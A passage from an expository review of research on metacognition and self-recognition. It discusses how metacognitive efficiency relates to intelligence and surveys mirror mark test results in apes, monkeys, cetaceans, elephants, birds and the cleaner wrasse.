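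A similar study of uncertainty monitoring would need about 29 species to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and more in practice, because species are related. Until someone runs one, the lack of a correlation in four species is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Intelligent students and good monitors

Across 149 samples from 118 articles, more intelligent students tended to score higher on metacognition, but the correlation was weak and its size depended on the type of measurement. Metacognition also predicted academic performance after researchers controlled for intelligence, so metacognition and intelligence are not simply the same thing. Muncer and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.37 between metacognition and performance in school mathematics, though its size also depended on whether researchers measured metacognition during a task or with a questionnaire.

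Some questionnaires measure metacognition by asking students whether they plan their work and check their answers. Students who know themselves poorly may answer wrongly, which weakens any correlation with ability. Measures taken during a task tend to give higher correlations. For instance, a researcher may have students think aloud while they solve a problem and score how well they plan and check. This avoids relying on students' beliefs about their habits, but it can inflate the correlation. Sensible planning is part of solving a problem intelligently, so it can raise both the metacognition score and the ability score.

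Neither method isolates uncertainty monitoring, the narrower ability that the animal experiments test. Researchers measure it in people by asking how confident they are in each answer, or how likely they are to remember each item later.

### How skill gets into the measure

The simplest score compares a person's prediction with their result. Suppose two students both predict that they will recall 80% of a list. One recalls 75% and the other 40%. The better student is off by 5 points and the worse one by 40, even if neither has any insight into their own memory. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, point out that many early reports of a positive link used this kind of score.

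Measures of sensitivity avoid that problem by looking at how confidence varies between one person's answers. But they have a different problem when people can guess. For example, two students might take a test of 100 two-option questions. Both know exactly which answers they know. They are confident about those, guess at the rest and are right on half their guesses.

| | Answers known | Lucky guesses | Correct answers given confidently | Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one |
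|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 80 | 10 | 80 of 90 | 94% |
| Weak student | 20 | 40 | 20 of 60 | 67% |

The last column is a standard measure of sensitivity, with ties counted as half. The strong student looks much more self-aware on this measure, although both students are equally good at judging what they know. The weak student scores lower because so many of her correct answers were lucky guesses.

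Perceptual tasks show the same effect. Rahnev compared people's scores on hard and easy versions of a task. Meta-*d*′ was higher on the easy versions by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, and the measure in the table by about 2.3, although people's insight was the same. A raw measure would likewise give intelligent people higher scores if they found a task easier, even if their insight were no better.

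One way to remove lucky guesses is to make people recall answers instead of choosing them. Hu and colleagues collected data from 43 experiments of this kind, with 2,406 participants. After studying each item, a participant judged how likely she was to remember it, and later she tried to recall it. To score her monitoring, they took every pair made up of one item she recalled and one she forgot, and calculated

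*G* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs in which she had given the recalled item the higher rating, and *D* the number in which she had given it the lower one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

People who recalled more had slightly lower scores (*r* = −0.10). The correlation was negative in 31 of the 43 experiments and did not differ significantly between types of material, age groups or countries. Hu and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence, because good learners remembered more of the items they had expected to forget. They found the same pattern in two new experiments with 102 and 481 participants.

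The paper's title makes the result sound more dramatic than it is. A correlation of −0.10 means that differences in learning ability account for 1% of the variance in monitoring, so a good learner is only slightly more likely than anyone else to be a poor monitor. Recalling a list of words is also not the same as being intelligent. The result does undermine the common view that good learners succeed partly because they monitor better, since much of the support for that view came from measures that favored good learners.

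### Intelligence and metacognitive efficiency

Metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio, removes the effect of skill by dividing metacognitive sensitivity by performance on the task. This makes it the right measure of whether intelligent people model themselves better, given what they know. Raw sensitivity, including the part that comes from skill, is more useful for deciding whose confidence to trust.

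*Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* (Palmer, David and Fleming, 2014) directly tested the link between metacognition and intelligence in adults aged 18 to 84. In a visual task, participants judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast and rated their confidence. The computer adjusted the difficulty to keep nearly everyone close to 70% correct. In a memory task, participants chose which of two words had been on a list. IQ had only a weak, non-significant correlation with metacognitive efficiency in each task (*r* = 0.12 and 0.11).

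Only 33 people contributed to the first correlation and 27 to the second. With 33 people, an observed correlation of 0.12 is compatible with anything from about −0.23 to 0.45. Noise makes matters worse. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by

√(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

When Rahnev compared M-ratios, a measure of metacognitive efficiency, from different days, their reliability was only 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400. If an IQ test has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and metacognitive efficiency would be observed as about 0.14 with 100 trials. A researcher would need around 400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

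Filippi, Ceccolini and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function from childhood to older age*, came closer to that number. They tested 330 people aged 7 to 80. In each of 100 trials, participants judged which of two circles held more dots and rated their confidence. They also solved puzzles from Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, and did tasks that measured working memory, planning and the ability to resist a misleading cue.

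A factor analysis sorted the scores into three groups. Reasoning, working memory and planning formed the first, response times on the misleading-cue task formed the second, and the M-ratio was the only score in the third. Filippi and colleagues report that over 99% of the M-ratio's variance was unique to it. The results imply a correlation of only about −0.05 between the M-ratio and Raven's matrices.

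The 99% figure shows only that the M-ratio shares almost nothing with the other scores. The M-ratio could be measuring a separate mental ability, or it could be mostly noise, since random numbers would also share almost nothing with those scores. Still, in a sample of this size, a true correlation of 0.3 would probably have produced some sign of a relationship.

The averages by age are more informative because noise in individual scores largely cancels out in a group. The 160 children solved 6.6 of the 12 puzzles on average, and the 78 young adults solved 9.9. The mean M-ratio was 0.99 for the children and 1.01 for the young adults. The young adults reasoned much better than the children but used the evidence behind their decisions no more efficiently when they rated their confidence.

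Other comparisons by age are less consistent. Palmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which efficiency rose between the ages of 11 and 18, but in their own sample it fell with age in the visual task (*r* = −0.38). Filippi and colleagues describe efficiency in old age as preserved in one passage and as steeply declining in another, but their age groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.096). Growing up changes many things besides reasoning, so comparisons by age cannot replace a comparison between people of the same age.

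Palmer and colleagues did find one link with ability. People who did better on a separate test of memory for stories also had higher efficiency in the memory task, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. Story-memory scores did not predict efficiency in the visual task. These correlations come from fewer than 30 people, but they raise the possibility that self-monitoring rises with ability within a domain even if it does not rise with general intelligence.

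### Whether the M-ratio really removes skill

These null results depend on the M-ratio separating monitoring from performance, and several recent findings cast doubt on how well it does so. In Rahnev's comparison of easy and hard tasks, the M-ratio was far less affected by difficulty than the raw measures, but it slightly overcorrected, falling by an average of 0.18 standard deviations as tasks became easier. Subtracting *d*′ from meta-*d*′, instead of dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ as the M-ratio does, overcorrected more (0.58). *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that neither method is fully independent of performance and that division works better.

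An overcorrection could hide a small advantage for intelligent people. If they find a task easier than others do, their M-ratios will come out slightly too low. This matters less for the visual tasks used by Palmer and colleagues and by Filippi and colleagues, because both teams adjusted the difficulty for each participant.

Adjusting the difficulty does not control for differences in caution. According to *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the M-ratio depends on how much evidence people wait for before they answer, and hastier answers tend to go with higher values, perhaps because more evidence arrives before people rate their confidence. If more intelligent people are more or less cautious than others, that difference could be mistaken for a difference in metacognition.

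Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, found larger problems with the M-ratio in a sample of 58 students. It correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.40) in a word-memory task and positively (0.30) in a task where students had to learn which of two options was rewarded more often. If the M-ratio removed the effect of skill, both correlations would have been near zero.

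They propose a different measure. For tests made up of separate questions, they first estimate each person's chance of answering each question correctly,

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>),

where θ is the person's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. They then ask how closely her confidence follows that chance, after allowing for any general tendency to rate herself too high or too low. If she has a 70% chance on each of three similar questions, ratings of 68, 71 and 72 indicate good metacognition, and ratings of 40, 70 and 95 indicate poor metacognition. They adapted the method for the learning task, where a person's chance of success changes as she learns.

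Somatori and Kunisato tried to build a measure of self-monitoring that was independent of performance. It did not correlate with accuracy in any of four tasks (*r* ranged from −0.06 to 0.15), which they treat as a sign that they succeeded. The result therefore does not show that self-monitoring is unrelated to ability, and they did not measure intelligence.

### A general factor of its own

Metacognition could also have a general factor separate from the one behind intelligence. People who monitor themselves well in one task would then do so in others, whatever their IQ. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 181 young adults. They remembered word pairs, answered general-knowledge questions, compared numbers of dots, and did a task that combined attention and working memory. Each task had 40 two-option questions, and participants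 rated their confidence after every answer.

The correlations in efficiency between the six pairs of tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and all but the one between the dots and the word pairs were clearly above zero. Shared skill cannot easily explain this result, because some of the correlations appeared between tasks on which performance was unrelated. General knowledge and dot comparison, for example, had the highest correlation in efficiency (0.69), but people who did well on one did not tend to do well on the other (*r* = −0.08).

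The strength of the correlations depends on the statistical method. Forty questions are too few for a good estimate of one person's M-ratio, so Mazancieux and colleagues used a model that estimates everyone's scores together and allows for the noise in each. When they calculated each person's M-ratio separately, only two of the six correlations remained significant, and the highest was 0.25. Their simulations suggest that the joint model is more accurate when there are few questions.

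They also suggest that the tasks might share cues to difficulty. In the dot task, anyone can see that comparing 30 dots with 50 is easier than comparing 48 with 50, and people largely agree on which general-knowledge questions are obscure. Someone who is good at judging the difficulty of questions could therefore rate her confidence well in both tasks. Word pairs offer fewer such cues, which would explain why efficiency in that task correlated less with efficiency in the dot task. If so, part of the general factor is skill at judging difficulty from cues that an outside observer could also use.

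The near-zero correlations with IQ and Raven's matrices are surprising, because intelligence seems like it should help people judge how hard a task is. The choice of tasks may explain this. Palmer and colleagues, like Filippi and colleagues, kept the difficulty of each participant's visual task nearly constant, so there was little variation to judge, whereas Mazancieux and colleagues used questions that ranged from easy to hard. Mazancieux's participants did not take an intelligence test, so we don't know whether those with high metacognitive efficiency across all four tasks were also more intelligent.

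## The mirror mark test in apes, cetaceans, elephants and corvids

The mark test concerns an animal's model of its own body, because an animal that uses a mirror to find a mark on its face has to connect the body it sees with the body it feels. This differs from confidence tests, which concern a subject's model of its own knowledge. The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first results from chimpanzees in 1970.

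### Gallup's procedure

Gallup, in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, describes how he tested young chimpanzees born in the wild:

1. He kept each chimpanzee alone in a small cage facing a full-length mirror for ten days.
2. He anesthetized it, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure that he could neither smell nor feel it.
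3. After the chimpanzee woke up, observers counted how often it touched the marked spots without a mirror.
4. He brought the mirror back, and they counted again.
5. He also marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror, and then gave them one.

The chimpanzees that were familiar with the mirror touched the marks over 25 times as often with it present as without it. Some looked at or smelled the fingers they had used. The chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the dye and reacted to their reflection as if it were another chimpanzee.

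Researchers now describe three stages in an animal's response to a mirror. It first explores the mirror or treats the image as a stranger, as Gallup's chimpanzees did when they bobbed, called and threatened it. It may then begin contingency testing, making odd, repetitive movements as if checking whether the image copies them. In the last stage, its behavior is self-directed. After two or three days, Gallup's chimpanzees were using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth. Gallup added the marks because he doubted that others would accept his impressions of this behavior.

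Anesthesia keeps the animal from noticing that someone has marked it. Experimenters who mark an awake animal need to apply a sham mark in the same way, using water or a colorless substance. If the animal inspects the sham mark as much as the real one, it is probably responding to the touch. Some experimenters also put a mark where the animal can see it directly, such as on the wrist, to check whether it is interested in marks.

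### Whether chimpanzees use the mirror to find the marks

Gallup argues that a chimpanzee that touches the marks recognizes its reflection, that this recognition requires a concept of oneself, and that an animal with such a concept can use its own experience to work out what others think and feel.

In *Self-recognition in primates* (1995), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputed even the first step. She pointed out that the period without a mirror always came first, a few hours after the anesthetic. Chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway. If the anesthetic was still wearing off during the first count, they would touch the marks more often during the second even if they ignored the mirror.

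Gallup had reported only group totals, and later experiments found smaller effects. In one, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. The standard deviation with the mirror was 8.0, about twice the average, so a few animals must have made most of the touches. In another, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with a mirror than without one.

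Heyes proposed also counting touches to the unmarked ear and eyebrow. A chimpanzee recovering from anesthesia should touch both sides of its face more, while one that has seen the marks should touch mainly the marked spots, and only when it has a mirror. Povinelli and colleagues published a test of this kind in 1997. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, reports that the chimpanzees touched the marked spots almost exclusively, and did so when they could see themselves. Chimpanzees that recognize themselves also touch the marks most just after the mirror appears and then lose interest, whereas recovery from a drug should produce a gradual rise in touching.

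These results largely answer Heyes's objection for chimpanzees. Mitchell and Anderson also reject her explanation, though they agree with her that recognizing oneself need not involve understanding minds.

### From a reflection to a self-concept

Gallup then argues that an animal cannot identify an image as itself unless it already has a sense of its own identity. His main evidence comes from chimpanzees reared in isolation. After nine days with a mirror, they showed no self-directed behavior, and in the mark test wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones did. Gallup took this to mean that an animal develops a self-concept by seeing itself as others see it. But he conceded that isolation might have impaired the chimpanzees' ability to learn, or that a chimpanzee that has never met another might not notice anything odd about its reflection.

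*Wild recognition* (Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a simpler explanation from the psychologist Robert Mitchell. In his account, an animal needs two abilities to pass. It must understand that things in a mirror correspond to things in front of it, and it must match the movements it feels to movements it sees, which he calls kinesthetic-visual matching. For example, a chimpanzee feels its arm rise and sees an arm in the mirror rise at the same moment. After many such matches, it treats the body in the mirror as a view of its own. When it sees a red patch on the image's eyebrow, it can then reach for its own eyebrow without thinking of itself as an individual with a past or a mind.

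This still counts as self-modeling, but it is narrower than Gallup's self-concept. The psychologist Alain Morin makes a related distinction between public self-awareness, of what others can observe, such as one's body and behavior, and private self-awareness, of one's thoughts, feelings and memories. He argues that recognizing oneself in a mirror requires only the public kind.

Rhesus macaques are a good reason to treat mirror self-recognition and memory monitoring as separate abilities. They apparently use private information when they decline memory tests, yet they fail the mark test without special training. If that failure meant they had no self-concept, then an animal could monitor its own memory without one.

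Heyes also points out that in one large study, chimpanzees' self-directed behavior in front of a mirror increased until about age 15 and then fell sharply. Chimpanzees seem unlikely to acquire a self-concept and then lose it as adults. They may lose interest in mirrors instead, but if so, a mirror is a poor test for a self-concept.

Gallup and colleagues cite patients with frontal cortex damage who have trouble recognizing their own faces, evaluating themselves and remembering their own past. This fits the idea that one self-concept supports all three abilities, but an injury can also affect several separate abilities at once.

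### From a self-concept to other minds

The third step is intuitively appealing. You may hold a door open for someone carrying a large box because you remember needing help in the same situation. Gallup and colleagues infer that animals that fail to recognize themselves should also lack sympathy, gratitude and deliberate deception.

Their best evidence comes from children, most of whom begin to pass the mark test between 18 months and two years. Those who recognized themselves at this age were more likely to help or comfort their mother when she pretended to be upset. But toddlers get better at many things at once, so the two abilities may develop together without one depending on the other. According to Proust, children also recognize themselves years before they can think about knowledge and belief.

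Autistic children often recognize themselves later than other children, and as many as 30% may never do so. Because autistic children also tend to have difficulty inferring what others think, Gallup and colleagues take this as support for a link between the two abilities. But at least 70% do recognize themselves despite that difficulty. Failing the test is also a poor guide to whether a child understands other people. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) cites a study in which only two of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years passed, and there is no reason to think the other 80 lacked that understanding.

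### Great apes

The results for chimpanzees and orangutans are the most consistent. Several bonobos in two captive groups have used mirrors to explore their own bodies. *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* reports that experience with a mirror reduced the time bonobos spent looking at images of themselves, but not at images of unfamiliar bonobos. They evidently told the two apart, though perhaps only because they had seen their own image more often.

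Results for gorillas are mixed. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (Suarez and Gallup, 1981) reported that gorillas were interested in marks they could see directly but did not use a mirror to find the others. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (Murray, Anderson and Gallup, 2022) reviewed 21 studies, 15 of which included a mark test. None of the four gorillas in the 1981 experiment passed, but two of four had passed in an earlier one.

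Gorillas are more closely related to humans and chimpanzees than orangutans are, so if gorillas lack the ability to recognize themselves, their ancestors probably lost it. Povinelli suggested that the ability could reappear under unusual conditions, as in Koko, a gorilla that people had raised and taught signs. But *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026) describes Xebo, a gorilla that grew up among gorillas in a zoo and still seemed to recognize himself. Upbringing may matter for chimpanzees too, since wild chimpanzees with access to a large mirror over three years showed no sign of recognizing themselves.

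### Monkeys

Monkeys have had many more chances than apes. Gallup gave one macaque over 2,400 hours with a mirror across five months, and other researchers gave baboons up to 250 hours, without success. Yet monkeys can learn how mirrors work well enough to turn around and take food they see reflected in one.

Most of these experiments involved a few captive animals. Ahmad and colleagues tested wild chacma baboons in Namibia, marking them with a laser pointer to avoid capturing them. They shone the laser on a baboon's hand or foot, where it could see the mark directly, or on its cheek or ear, with or without a mirror in front of it.

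| Position of the mark | Tests | Tests in which the baboon touched it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot, no mirror | 123 | 79 |
| Cheek or ear, no mirror | 103 | 1 |
| Cheek or ear, facing a mirror | 135 | 1 |

The 135 mirror tests involved 51 baboons. The animals were clearly interested in laser marks they could see directly, so indifference to the laser does not explain their failure. But their recorded experience with the mirror before a test had a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 200, while Gallup's chimpanzees needed two or three days. Ahmad and colleagues also did not check how visible the laser spot was in the mirror from different angles. The result is good evidence that wild baboons do not recognize themselves quickly, but weaker evidence that they cannot learn to.

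The baboons did seem to learn something about the mirror. Some startled when a dominant baboon appeared in it, then looked over their shoulders, though they might also have heard the other animal coming.

With training, macaques can learn to use mirrors to examine themselves. In 2015, Chang and colleagues shone an irritating laser on the faces of monkeys sitting in front of a mirror, so that the monkeys felt and saw the spot at the same time. After two to five weeks of this training, they also touched marks that they could see but not feel. Five of the seven trained monkeys then began using mirrors to examine parts of their bodies they could not normally see, which they had not been trained to do.

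This supports Mitchell's explanation. The training taught the monkeys to connect what they saw with what they felt, and self-directed behavior followed. The training probably did not make them more capable in general.

The behaviorist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues used rewards to train three pigeons to peck dots on their own bodies, and then to use a mirror to find dots on a wall behind them. The pigeons then pecked at dots on their chests that they could see only in the mirror. Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) reports that Japanese researchers later replicated the result. But unlike the macaques, the pigeons did not go on to explore their bodies with the mirror, so they may have learned only the response that earned them food.

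### Dolphins

A dolphin cannot touch a mark on its head, so researchers judge whether it turns the marked part of its body toward the mirror more than it did before it was marked. This requires more interpretation than counting touches, because some part of a dolphin's body will face the mirror whenever the dolphin swims past.

In 2001, Reiss and Marino reported that two adult male bottlenose dolphins had passed the mark test. Morrison and Reiss then followed two young dolphins for three years (*Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins*, 2018). One, Bayley, regularly showed what they considered self-directed behavior at seven months, earlier than children usually do. She passed one of three mark tests, and the other, Foster, passed five of nine.

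Some of those passes are doubtful. In three of Foster's tests, the marker malfunctioned and left a mark that was partly or completely invisible. Morrison and Reiss counted two of these as passes because he still turned the part of his body that had been marked to the mirror, and they reasoned that he had learned from earlier tests to expect a mark. But he may have been responding to the touch, and they had not used sham marks beforehand to rule that out.

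Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, designed a better test. They drew a circle around each eye of four dolphins. On some trials, one circle was yellow and the other transparent, and on others both were transparent, so both eyes were always touched the same way. A dolphin's eyes are on the sides of its head, so the researchers could tell which side it was inspecting by which eye faced the mirror.

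Three of the four dolphins spent longer at the mirror when they had a yellow mark. The males usually swam counterclockwise, with their right eye facing the mirror, but they mostly turned their left eye to it when the yellow mark was on the left. Marking the right eye made no significant difference, perhaps because they already favored that side. The fourth dolphin ignored the mirror but turned its marked eye toward the water's surface, which can also act as a mirror.

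Two of the dolphins could also watch a marked companion through a net, and they did not look at the companion longer when its mark was yellow, which counts against a general interest in yellow circles. This is the best evidence of mirror use in dolphins, though Loth and colleagues accept that kinesthetic-visual matching could explain it.

### Belugas

In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2001 recordings of four whales at the New York Aquarium. The whales saw either a mirror or a sheet of transparent plastic at an underwater window. Two took little interest in either. The others, Natasha and her daughter Maris, bit bubbles they had blown, rolled over and opened their mouths in front of the mirror. Mildener and colleagues counted 35 self-directed events from Natasha at the mirror and four at the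 plastic, and 68 from Maris at the mirror and none at the plastic.

The plastic was an imperfect control because it was partly reflective. Natasha's four self-directed events at the plastic all came after she had used the mirror, so she may have been using the plastic as a mirror too. The reflections would tend to shrink the difference between the two conditions, so they do not explain why the whales showed more self-directed behavior at the mirror.

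It is also unclear whether the behavior was self-directed. Belugas play with bubbles when they have no mirror, and half of Maris's 68 events were bubble biting. The mirror was transparent from the camera's side. In a pilot study, Loth and colleagues found that dolphins could sometimes see through such mirrors into the room behind, which seemed to prompt behavior other researchers had called self-directed. Mildener and colleagues kept the space behind their mirror dark to prevent this.

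Natasha's third test was the only pass among the 28 mark tests that the researchers could analyze. After the trainers marked her behind the right ear, she spent 220 seconds at the mirror, compared with 23 before, and had the marked side toward it for 85% of that time, up from 35%. She generally preferred to look at the mirror with her right eye, which might partly explain why she showed that side more, but not why she stayed nearly ten times as long. Neither whale turned a sham-marked area to the mirror, which makes touch a less likely explanation, but one pass in 28 tests is still weak evidence.

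### Elephants

Elephants can touch their heads with their trunks, so experimenters can score them much as they score apes. In 2006, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss gave three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror large enough to show their whole bodies. They painted a visible mark on one side of each elephant's head and a sham mark on the other. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the visible mark. The other two did not, and Happy did not touch the mark again in later tests.

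In an earlier experiment by Povinelli, Asian elephants failed the mark test, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. Plotnik and colleagues thought the elephants might have failed because the mirror was small and they could not get close to it. Happy's result is hard to explain as a response to touch, but it comes from one animal on one occasion.

### Corvids, parrots and chickens

In 2008, Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün put colored stickers on the throats of five magpies, where the birds could see them only in a mirror. The sham marks were black stickers, which were hard to see against black feathers. Two of the magpies scratched at the colored stickers when they had a mirror. Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found no evidence of self-recognition.

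Birds may try to remove the stickers because they feel them, not because they see them in the mirror. When Soler's group tested nine jackdaws in 2014, the birds tried to remove the stickers about as often without a mirror as with one, so they could probably feel them. The black stickers should control for this in magpies, but with so few birds, chance differences in how the stickers felt could have affected the results.

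Indian house crows are the only other corvids reported to pass, but a later experiment, *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, did not find the same behavior in them. Many other corvids have failed. Carrion crows and ravens watch the mirror, and some move as if testing the image, but they do not use it to find marks. Among parrots, Van Buuren and colleagues found no self-recognition in keas or Goffin's cockatoos in 2019, and grey parrots have used mirrors to find hidden objects without showing that they recognized themselves.

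A bird that fails the mark test may still treat its reflection differently from another bird. Roosters call to warn companions of a bird of prey but stay silent when they are alone. In an experiment that Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe, roosters saw the shadow of a predator pass overhead. They called if they could see another rooster through a transparent panel, but not if they saw only their own reflection. Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that the roosters knew the image was not another rooster, which is a weaker claim than that they recognized themselves. A reflection that copies every movement may not behave enough like a companion to prompt a warning.

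### Who counts as passing

Gallup and his collaborator James Anderson hold that humans, chimpanzees and orangutans are the only animals that have clearly and repeatedly passed the mark test. They have criticized the dolphin experiments for poor controls and for how researchers classified the animals' movements. They also found it odd that dolphins kept inspecting a harmless mark, even though chimpanzees soon lose interest in one.

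Loth and colleagues answered some of this criticism by measuring which eye faced the mirror and by marking both sides at once. Their dolphins also looked for only about a second and a half at a time. Mildener and colleagues argue that clear self-directed behavior should be enough, especially in animals that cannot touch a mark. But this makes the result depend on how observers interpret behavior such as biting bubbles, which is the uncertainty the mark test was meant to remove.

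The primatologist Frans de Waal proposes that self-recognition comes in degrees, and objects to dividing species into those that pass and those that fail. Capuchins, for example, fail the mark test but are friendlier and less anxious toward their reflection than toward an unfamiliar capuchin. De Veer and van den Bos (1999), in *A critical review of methodology and interpretation of mirror self-recognition research*, likewise concluded that it was not yet clear whether animals that fail lack the ability or the method fails to detect it.

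Gallup and Anderson are right to ask for repeated success. By that standard, the evidence for elephants, belugas and magpies is limited, while the evidence for dolphins is stronger than Gallup and Anderson allow. But their standard is better at establishing which species can recognize themselves in a mirror than which can't.

### Self-recognition and general ability

Researchers chose to test great apes, dolphins and elephants partly because these animals have large brains, live in complex societies and do well on many other tasks. This may help explain why the list of species that pass seems to follow general capability. Mildener and colleagues considered belugas promising because of their large, complex brains and social lives, and Gallup was interested in porpoises for similar reasons. A species also tends to join the list when a single animal passes once, and that becomes more likely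 as researchers run more tests.

This selection cannot explain everything, because monkeys have been tested many times and still fail. But their failure is not closely related to their other abilities either. Gallup noted that monkeys and great apes differ only gradually on most psychological tasks, and he was puzzled that they differ abruptly in front of mirrors. He suggested that self-awareness might increase gradually but produce self-recognition only above some threshold. If reaching that threshold depended on general capability, the most capable monkeys should be the most likely to pass. Anderson and Marchal tested tool-using macaques and capuchins in 1994 and found no relationship between tool use and self-recognition.

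Ravens are a stronger exception. In 2020, Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens tests adapted from a primate battery, covering spatial skills, quantities, cause and effect, communication and social learning. By four months old, the ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, but not on the spatial ones. If passing the mark test closely followed general capability, ravens should pass it, but they have not.

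Ravens and parrots show that high general capability is not enough to pass the mirror mark test. Their failures do not prove that a capable animal can lack a model of its own body, because animals can fail the test for many reasons. The strongest challenge to the idea that high capability is necessary comes from the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish with a much smaller brain that has passed several versions of the test.

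## The cleaner wrasse and the problem of false negatives

The cleaner wrasse eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. It finds them by looking for small dark spots, so it is likely to care about a mark on its own body. But this also makes its success on the mirror test hard to interpret, because it might react to a spot in the mirror without recognizing itself.

### The first mark test

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten wild-caught wrasses a mirror that covered one wall of the tank. Seven attacked their reflections at first but stopped within a week. Meanwhile, they began making odd movements at the mirror, such as swimming upside down, which wrasses did not make toward a real fish behind glass.

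The experimenters then anesthetized the fish and injected a small spot of brown plastic under the skin. A wrasse has no hands to touch a mark with, but many fish scrape themselves against rock or sand to remove parasites, so the experimenters counted scrapes. Four fish had the mark on the throat, where they could see it only in the mirror. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None did so before the injections, after an injection of transparent plastic, or with a brown mark but no mirror.

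Kohda and colleagues concluded that the fish met the criteria of the mark test but that this did not make them self-aware. A fish might treat the reflection as a view of its own body without any wider concept of itself.

Gallup did not even accept that the fish recognized themselves. He suggested to National Geographic that a wrasse may take its reflection for another fish with a parasite, and scrape its own throat to alert that fish to the parasite. Alex Jordan, one of the experimenters, calls this explanation "incredibly far-fetched" in Quanta Magazine's *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test*. Gallup also objected, in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, that wrasses have a hardwired interest in marks that look like parasites. But a wrasse normally removes a parasite from another fish by biting it, and these fish scraped their own throats instead. They also ignored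 identical marks on the mirror.

De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected that an injected mark may itch or hurt. The transparent injections showed that the feeling alone does not cause scraping, but the feeling and the sight of the mark together might. Rhesus macaques, for example, fail the ordinary mark test but use a mirror to groom around head implants, which they can feel. De Waal added that the most convincing evidence would be behavior an animal never shows without a mirror, as researchers have reported in dolphins, whereas scraping is a fixed pattern of movement in many fish.

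### A larger replication

In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) designed new experiments to address these objections. Each test lasted two hours.

| Condition | Fish | Throat scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Brown mark, mirror visible | 14 | All 14 scraped, about 2.4 times an hour |
| Brown mark, no mirror visible | 14 | None |
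| Blue or green mark, mirror visible | 6 | None |
| Brown mark injected more deeply | 6 | About as often without the mirror as with it |
| Brown mark, facing a marked neighbor through glass | 6 | None |
| Brown mark, first experience of a mirror | 9 | 5 scraped, but less often |

The deep injections show that a wrasse with an irritated throat scrapes it whether or not it can see a mirror. Fish with ordinary marks did not scrape without a mirror, so those marks probably didn't itch. The blue and green marks should have felt the same as the brown ones, but no fish scraped them. These results don't rule out that a faint feeling causes scraping when a fish also sees something like a parasite.

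The test with neighbors addresses that possibility. Each fish had a brown mark on its own throat and could see one on another fish, yet none scraped. At the usual rate, the six fish would have scraped about 28 times in total. The result also counts against Gallup's explanation that a fish scrapes to alert another, since the fish should then have scraped here.

Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) review the evidence in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. They count 37 passes among 38 fish with a brown mark and none among ten with a blue or green mark. But the experimenters used the same six fish for both blue and green, so ten is the number of tests, not fish.

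Kohda's group also moved the mirror to the other end of the tank. Rhesus macaques that have grown used to a mirror become aggressive again when someone moves it, but six wrasses did not. The wrasses had therefore not simply learned that the fish at one wall was harmless. Kohda and colleagues acknowledge that the wrasses might still have taken the reflection for one particular fish and grown used to it.

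Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, did not count the wrasse among the species that recognize themselves. They ask for repeated success, which should ideally come from different laboratories. New experimenters ran much of the 2022 work, but all the wrasse experiments described here come from one group in Osaka.

### Recognizing a photograph

Movement matching, in which an animal connects the movements it feels with those it sees, could explain all these passes, because a reflection, unlike a neighbor, moves exactly when the fish does. A photograph doesn't move, so a fish that recognizes itself in one must be using something it remembers.

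Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed ten wrasses photographs of themselves and of strangers. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked both about equally, averaging 24.5 and 26.6 attacks in five minutes. After passing the mark test, they attacked their own photograph only 1.4 times on average but a stranger's 20.2 times. They were evidently responding to the face, because photographs combining their own face with a stranger's body drew 2.1 attacks, while those combining a stranger's face with their own body drew 19.0.

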